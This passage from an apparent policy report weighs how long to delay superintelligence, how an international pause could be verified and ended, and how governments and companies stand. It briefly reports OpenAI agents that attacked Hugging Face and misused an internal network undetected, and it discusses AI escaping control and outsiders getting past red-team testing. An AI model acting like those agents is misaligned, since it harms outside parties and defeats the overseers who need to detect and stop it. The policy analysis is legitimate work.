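| 10th | 7.7% | 0.77 points | 64 million |
| 11th | 7% | 0.7 points | 57 million |

Delaying superintelligence for a tenth year would save slightly more than the 62 million lives that superintelligence would have saved that year. An eleventh year of delay would save fewer than 62 million, so the delay should last ten years. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, the delay should last 16 years.

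The delay should be much longer if future generations count, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. If there would be nine future people for every person alive today, the delay should last 32 years, and each further tenfold increase in the number of lives at stake adds about 22 more. Other dangers limit how long the delay should be. If something else, such as an engineered pandemic, had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger, waiting would stop being worthwhile after about 29 years, however many future people counted.

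In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. He says in a preface to the online version that he had planned to analyse the question from their point of view too, but put this off and might never do it. He also counts years of life instead of lives, assuming that people today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well, because everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately is better for people alive today than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

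But the choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also works out the best delay, *t*:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a success. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the formula recommends launching at once. It gives these delays:

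| Initial risk | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile if safety work is very slow. If the work is very fast, a short delay is enough to complete most of it. The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a slow or moderate pace.

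With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best delay of eight months, while the simple count above gave ten years. The difference comes mainly from the death rate. Bostrom assumes a constant 2.5% a year, more than three times today's 0.76%. With today's rate, his formula would give about 11 years. The world's population is young, so 2.5% is too high for the next few years, but 0.76% is too low in the long run, since it would give people an average of 132 more years to live. Under the same assumptions about risk, the best delay for people alive today is probably between eight months and 11 years.

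Bostrom would move quickly until an advanced AI system is finished, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that developers can keep the system under control while they study it, which OpenAI failed to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Häggström finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from a cure for ageing than most younger critics.

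### Two models from economics

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives an example in which AI raises people's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year. Jones starts with a value of six times annual consumption. The value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When it reaches ten, they should stop using AI.

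In Jones's example, how long people should run the AI depends on how quickly they tire of extra wealth. On one common assumption, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer. If wealth loses its appeal faster, as economists also often assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of around 4%. The tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates, as Bostrom notes. Because Jones's example keeps the yearly risk constant, it can show when to stop for good but not whether a temporary pause would make AI safer.

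In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT consider how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might cause irreversible harm. Industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back after a disaster, so using it in only a few industries at first limits the damage while people learn whether it is dangerous. For example, suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a 25% chance of revealing itself each year. After five years without trouble, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 6%, and they can use it more widely.

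Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Private companies adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the harm. This is a strong argument for gradual release, but it depends on people surviving early harm and learning from it. It is less useful for a system whose first serious failure would leave no chance to recover, and it does not cover laboratory accidents that happen before adoption.

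### Building the brakes first

Many people who disagree about when to slow down could agree to prepare now, which the employees' letter of July 2026 requested. A chip register, trained inspectors and chips with off-switches all take years to develop, and governments can start on them without stopping any training runs. Some money and effort would be wasted if the danger turned out to be small, but governments would not have to invent an authority during an emergency if it turned out to be large.

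Gan describes Plan A, a timetable for restraint proposed by the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause under mutual inspection in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

Plan A could start too late or end too early. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI might speed up its own development as soon as 2027, two years before the agreement would exist. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, monitoring stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If both countries did matching safety research that each could verify, the pause would extend only to 25.5 months, far short of five years.

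Governments would also have to decide in advance when research must slow down, or companies could always argue that the danger was still some way off. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to report signs of recursive self-improvement, which could supply a trigger. Suppose companies had to slow down once AI had doubled the speed of research. METR estimated Anthropic's overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of it to AI. If the rule required the low end of such an estimate to reach 2, the company could have continued, but if it used the high end, the company would already have had to slow down. The authority would therefore have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate as well as what to measure.

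### What should end a pause?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none includes a test for when the agreement has succeeded and can end. Most explain only how a country can leave. An AI agreement needs such a test because most of its supporters want to resume development eventually.

Finke assumes a ceiling on training compute that NATO's members and China have agreed to, and looks for conditions under which they should raise it. A good condition would have four properties, listed here in the order of importance that he suggests:

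1. Accuracy: it captures whether the risk has really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out, which makes it less likely to cheat.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether somebody has met the condition.
4. Precedent: something similar has worked in earlier agreements.

He then grades seven possibilities:

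| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
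| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | – | High | – | Medium |

Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate, but a test of it can mislead. In one example he gives, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

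A count of incidents is simpler, but governments can learn little from it about more powerful models that nobody has yet built. Somebody who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. A time limit is simplest of all, but it doesn't depend on how much safety researchers have achieved. In Gan's scenario, the safety work for the final model would take at least 17 months even if a laboratory used all its compute for it. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

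Finke recommends combining several of these ideas. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

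The plan gives governments time to learn before they commit to a test. But the agreement ends unless they renew it, so a government that wanted to resume development could end the pause by refusing, even if AI were no safer. If the pause instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, one cautious government could block development indefinitely. Bostrom worries about this kind of indefinite delay, in which a body with broad control over timing decides "not today" at each planned restart date.

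Finke prefers to raise the compute ceiling in steps, which would reduce the harm from lifting it too early or too late. Governments might accept weaker evidence for a small increase than for removing the limit, and they could stop again if the next generation of models behaved badly. This would work only if each step were small enough for its failures to be survivable, and if the authority kept its inspectors and its power to halt training after the pause ended.

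## Would governments accept it?

The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, have not agreed to limit AI research. By December 2026 they had agreed to discuss its risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions. Several other governments want to go further, but they have little power over training runs in other countries.

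### The United States

President Trump opposes a slowdown. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would not happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* describes a post in which he wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Anews, 2026, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*).

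Trump's administration does restrict AI when it sees a threat to national security. Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both. In December the National Security Agency asked two companies to pause their cryptography research. These cases suggest that Trump objects less to government power over AI companies than to sharing that power with other countries or using it to slow the whole industry.

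Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence on the first day, and Greg Casar, who co-wrote the Sanders bill, replied "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and demands for documents first, and says comprehensive legislation may still not pass unless there is a major incident.

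Bipartisan bills have better prospects, but they are narrower. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way to shut them down. Three senior officials could intervene if a system was causing harm. The act would help against a rogue agent, but it would not let anyone stop a training run merely because the resulting model might be dangerous. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a Republican.

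### China

Chinese officials often speak about the dangers of AI, but they have not publicly offered to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Amodei's proposal by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, took this to mean China had no plans to slow down, but Guo neither accepted nor refused a limit in the published remarks.

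NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants both a slowdown and tighter controls on exporting advanced AI technology to China, so Chinese officials could reasonably see his plan as a request to stay behind. Soviet officials had a similar reason to distrust the Baruch Plan.

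President Xi Jinping has been more conciliatory. In Washington in September, he said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China's account of the talks adds that they could jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). White reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called AI a potential threat to the Communist Party. But China can use its own laws to guard against misuse or political instability without slowing research.

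China has also founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Its founding members include Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, and it is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. They do not include restricting research. Xi also offered 5,000 AI training places over five years, mainly to help developing countries use the technology.

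The export controls that China proposed on October 16 would restrict who can obtain its technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, but exempt technology that is already public. They would not limit how fast Chinese laboratories develop any of the 23 at home.

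### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI, two years after the last official one (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In September they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House confirmed this (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), as did the Chinese state news agency (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

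Trump did not want the US-China talks on AI to produce limits. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as writing beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

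When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. Bessent announced the agreement in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but did not describe any way to check compliance. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

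An incident channel does not oblige either country to admit inspectors or slow anything down, but a pause would need such a channel so that each government could ask about suspicious activity. A government also can't report what it doesn't know. OpenAI's agents misused its internal network for weeks before its leaders understood what was happening, during which American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing.

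### The United Nations, Britain and the Paris Call

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, The Brussels Times reported. The UN created a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI in 2025, and 163 countries sent delegations to the first dialogue. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both the panel and the dialogue, says governments cannot review them, and perhaps give them more power, until 2027 or 2028. The General Assembly could pass a resolution sooner, but Oweke considers it "an extremely uphill task" to persuade the US government to trust the UN.

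Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on November 30 that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These measures would not necessarily slow research, but independent checks could if a model had to pass them before training continued. Britain also has limited influence over American companies. White reports that Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

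French president Emmanuel Macron gathered a smaller group to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. It included six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

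Some legislators want stronger measures than their governments do. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, says more than 150 legislators in Britain and Canada support binding limits, up to and including a ban.

### What the public wants

Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. The polling company YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for one. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, asked broader questions in 2025.

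| Poll | US adults in sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a description of the letter and its warning of "profound risks" | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | Support for a pause on AI research, in more neutral wording | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
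| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

Polls by YouGov and Rethink Priorities in the same month differed by 18 percentage points in support for a pause. YouGov told people that technology leaders were worried, while Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which about a fifth of people chose. Gallup's question made faster AI development less attractive by pairing it with weaker protection for people's data. The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure overstates support for a permanent ban because it combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe.

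More recent polls show that voters care about AI, but not that they want a slowdown. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. MeriTalk reported that the figure was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and water use. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Giella that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but few people would say they opposed safety.

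None of these questions asked whether people would still want a slowdown if China refused to join, which is Trump's main objection.

### Companies for and against

The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. A pause would reduce demand for Nvidia's main product, the chips used for training. NDTV Profit reported that shares in several other chip companies fell by up to 7% after Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slowdown, although a high oil price was also unsettling the markets.

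Meta has a different reason to object. It was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and a limit that slowed every company equally would make catching up harder. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

The companies that support restraint also have something to gain. A leading company benefits if the law slows its rivals or if new competitors cannot afford to comply. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. White reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports independent evaluators but has said that a handful of entities must not control AI.

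One way to test this suspicion is to look at which companies each proposal would hurt. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be expensive for Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models. Tighter export controls would mostly hurt its Chinese rivals. The sceptics' case is supported by the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn, which was weaker than Amodei's essay. It is not supported by his framework's exemption for most small developers.

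Commercial interest also does not explain why some employees have left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He may be wrong about the danger, but he gained no market protection by resigning.

### Agreement after a shock

Garekar thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. The attack on Hugging Face is modest evidence that incidents bring governments together. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but they had already decided in May to hold a dialogue. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme also led to stronger nuclear inspections, but only six years later.

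An incident would ease the fear of being overtaken only if it changed what leaders thought they could gain by finishing first. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, including itself, because the system could overpower the country's own security forces. If two rival governments both believed this, neither would want to finish first. As in the assurance game, each would also need confidence that the other believed it, which public statements alone are unlikely to provide.

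A frightening incident could also speed up the race. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, many politicians would probably demand faster American development and fewer chip sales. An accident that harmed both countries, or one that a company inflicted on itself, would be a better basis for cooperation.

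### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) propose a theory that does not rely on trust. They argue that if one great power tried to build an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every great power expects this, none has much reason to try. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

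A government that suspected a rival could respond in increasingly severe ways:

1. It spies on the project to learn how close it is to success.
2. It secretly damages the project through insiders or hackers.
3. It openly attacks the data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these threats clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They doubt that a treaty alone could achieve the same result, because armies want many of the capabilities it would forbid.

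On this theory, a country that slows down can avoid being overtaken by sabotaging its rival's project. Whether the threat deters the rival depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a laboratory gets 6 if both slow down and 9 if it races alone. Suppose the same numbers apply to countries, and a country whose project is sabotaged gets 3. If *p* is the chance of successful sabotage, racing alone is worth 9 − 6*p* on average, which is less than 6 only if *p* is above one half. A country with a 70% chance of noticing its rival's project in time and a 70% chance of then stopping it would succeed 49% of the time, slightly too rarely to deter the rival.

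Noticing a dangerous project in time is probably harder than sabotaging it. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to happen before the dangerous model exists, because its builders could copy the weights to other sites within hours. If AI were improving itself quickly, a rival might have only weeks to decide whether to strike. The rival might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project and start a war over it. Inspections would reduce that danger, so governments that took the threat of sabotage seriously might come to prefer an authority with inspectors.

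### A coalition that holds the chips

In an essay defending its draft treaty, MIRI accepts that a leading country would probably be overtaken if it stopped alone. It argues that a group of countries could enforce a halt without every country joining if the group controlled the supply of AI chips. The group would need to include the United States and China, as well as countries such as Taiwan, where companies make the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, where the machines that print them are made.

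Members would cut off outsiders' chip supply, as the treaty provides, and would also ban AI services from outside the coalition. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for inspections. It would be illegal for researchers from member countries to help a forbidden project anywhere in the world, because a few experts who moved abroad could greatly advance a rival programme. If an outsider still came close to superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the outsider's hardware. A member could leave only after spending 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters.

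This is a good answer to fears about small countries, as long as those countries don't already have many chips. If the world had 20 million AI chips and one country outside the coalition held 1% of them, those 200,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of today's largest, in about five months. To be safe, the coalition would therefore have to recruit every country with a substantial stock of chips or remove that stock.

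MIRI expects an outsider's chips to wear out and become obsolete, but better algorithms could more than offset this. If a tenth of the chips failed each year while the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds, the remaining chips could do 2.7 times as much as the full stock could a year earlier. MIRI replies that a country short of compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Restrictions on helping outsiders would slow that research, but nobody knows by how much.

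The argument leaves out how the United States and China would come to join. If China stayed out, it would have its own chip industry, a large pool of researchers and a strong reason to see the coalition as an attempt to contain it. Bessent believes China is many years behind in making its own chips, so American export controls might delay it for a while. But the controls also give China a reason to become self-sufficient, and he said it was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still legally buy.

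A group concerned with the chip supply does exist. On November 15 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Taiwan, the Netherlands and China did not sign. The declaration is meant to secure the signatories' supplies for the AI industry. Four days after the signing, Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he would not let anyone stifle the industry.

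## What harm could the authority do?

The authority could abuse its power, or do damage even while using it honestly. Critics have warned of harms ranging from slower medical progress to a permanent world dictatorship. How serious these dangers are depends largely on how many people and activities the authority would have to watch.

### Surveillance and world government

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. According to his "vulnerable world hypothesis", if people keep developing technology, they will eventually draw a black ball, and devastation will then be extremely likely unless governments have become much better at policing their citizens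 and cooperating with each other.

In Bostrom's best-known example, anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,200 such people, too many for civilisation to survive. Stopping all of them, he writes, might require everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI to analyse the recordings, and officers to intervene when somebody behaves suspiciously. He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of global economic output. He also thinks that after a few cities had been lost, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, locking up 8,200 plotters would mean locking up 820,000 innocent people.

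Bostrom names some dangers of such a system and does not conclude that governments should build it. Dictators could use it to prevent rebellion. A world government with a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

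The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government meant to prevent catastrophes could be worse than the catastrophes. Writing on Econlib (2008), he warned that people who turn to world government for this purpose could be preparing the way for a totalitarian one. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. He had noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its controls after Mao. But people in those countries could see that others lived better elsewhere, and people under a world government would have no other country to compare it with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that nobody could escape its policies by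 moving abroad.

Caplan's 5% is a guess, but it helps illustrate the disagreement over whether an authority would prevent more harm than it caused. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and an authority would halve it. If the authority also raised the chance of lasting totalitarianism from 5% to 10%, it would do as much harm as good, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad.

Advocates of an AI authority can reply that it wouldn't need a world government or cameras around people's necks. Bostrom's surveillance is for technologies that any individual can use, whereas only a few companies and governments can train a frontier model. Inspectors would need to know the location and use of the chips for training, which most people don't own.

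This is a good reply for now, but it gets weaker as training takes fewer chips. At the estimated rates of progress in algorithms, in about two to eight years, 16 chips could reproduce today's frontier models with a year or less of running time. The authority would then have to inspect ordinary businesses, and if one consumer graphics card were ever enough, it would have to inspect homes. Some plans would also have inspectors watch people from the start, by interviewing leading researchers and tracking where they worked. A law could require a new vote before inspectors moved to smaller clusters, so that surveillance did not grow merely because algorithms had improved.

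A government could also misuse the authority to coerce AI companies. A president who could halt a training run might threaten to do so unless the company dropped a lawsuit or supplied the army. The Trump administration has already used export controls to force Anthropic to disable two models. Its reason was national security, and it may have been right, but the case shows how quickly a government can stop a company from offering a model.

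### Rules that suit the leading companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the body that regulates it. Companies usually know more about the subject than officials do and have more at stake than the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei called for pacing the following September, Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

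O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' letter, answers such accusations in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. He may well be right about his colleagues, but even sincere employees can contribute to capture by writing rules that suit their employer, because the precautions they know best are the ones their own company already takes.

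Such rules can be expensive for a smaller rival. Anthropic's contract with Accenture costs an average of $200 million a year. At that price, a company that had just passed the $500 million revenue threshold in Anthropic's proposed framework would spend 40% of its revenue on an evaluator. It would probably need a smaller contract, but some work, such as testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, costs about the same for a company of any size.

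Rules could also shut out open models, whose weights anyone can download, even if nobody intended this. A developer cannot switch off copies it has given away or monitor what people do with them, so it could not obey a law that required either. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay by Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, argues that openness can make AI safer because more people can find and counter threats, as they do in cybersecurity. He would regulate what people do with AI, hold those most responsible for a harm liable for it, and require companies to disclose what users need to know.

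Howard's approach works best when a person misuses a model and a court can hold that person responsible. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests. Also, nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be dangerous. An authority could reasonably restrict only the most capable open models, but that would protect the leading companies from some of their cheapest competition.

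Governments can make capture less likely by keeping the regulator separate from the industry's promoters. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to a new agency. MAGIC, the proposed international consortium, would have a similar conflict of interest, because its members would benefit from the world's only advanced AI laboratory while deciding how careful it should be. The authority could also choose the evaluators itself and charge the companies for them. This might be popular, since *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI.

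### Lost benefits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, responded to the Sanders-Casar bill the day it was announced. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, calls a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argues that more capable models could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He says the benefits are already tangible while many of the worst dangers are speculative, so safety research should continue alongside development.

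Castro's comparison is somewhat uneven, because the tangible benefits come from models that exist today, and most proposed pauses would leave those in use. The benefits of future models are predictions, and so are the dangers. His objection is stronger against the Sanders-Casar bill than against milder proposals, because the bill's broad definition of superintelligence could cover some models already on sale.

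The losses could still be large. If better models would add one percentage point a year to growth in a $30 trillion economy, a two-year pause would leave the economy about 2% smaller than it would have been, a loss of roughly $600 billion a year until it caught up. Patients would also wait longer for treatments. How much delay is worthwhile depends on risks that nobody can measure.

An authority might give these losses too little weight. Everyone would know whom to blame if it allowed a model that caused a disaster, but nobody could identify the patients who died because it blocked a model that would have helped to cure a disease. Officials would therefore have a reason to refuse too often, like Asimov's guardians in *The End of Eternity*.

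American drug regulation has had this problem. After Congress tightened the rules in 1962, some drugs reached American patients years later than European ones. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, and over the next few years the agency gave people with life-threatening illnesses faster access to new drugs. But the activists knew which drugs they were waiting for. People who might benefit from a model nobody has built are less likely to organise, so a law might have to require the authority to estimate the harm from each refusal.

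### Research that moves elsewhere

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, which publishes open models, wrote a post titled "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". She argued that a pause would push research underground or into countries with looser rules. She also expected it to slow safety research, because researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models.

No government has imposed a general pause since then, so her prediction remains untested, but the effects of chip restrictions partly support it. When the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies rented chips in other countries, and they remain only about six months behind. Her point about safety research is weaker now, because current models already misbehave in ways that researchers could learn from during a pause.

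Even without a pause, some research already happens out of public view, including OpenAI's work on the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. Moving research to new developers would make things worse only if they were less careful or harder to watch than the present ones, as a secret military project probably would be.

Castro applies the argument internationally, saying that China will not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does. Amodei accepts much of this. Eunews reports his view that laboratories in democratic countries can't slow down by more than America's lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. If the lead is six months and China keeps its present pace, American companies could work at half speed for a year before China caught up, or at 80% of full speed for two and a half years. A longer slowdown would need a bigger lead or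 China's agreement.

An authority that controlled the supply of chips could limit how much research moved abroad, since a researcher who left would still need a large cluster to train a frontier model. It would have much less control over small experiments and theoretical work, which a few people could continue almost anywhere.

### A temporary body that stays

The summary of Sanders and Casar's bill gives no deadline for the new regulator to finish the rules that would end the pause, so the regulator could prolong the pause by working slowly. Something similar has happened in biology, where some federally funded research stopped in 2025 to await a policy that then missed its deadline.

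A law can include an expiry date, but legislators often renew powers they created in an emergency. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry date forced Congress to debate the powers again, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, with a brief gap in 2015, until they lapsed in 2020.

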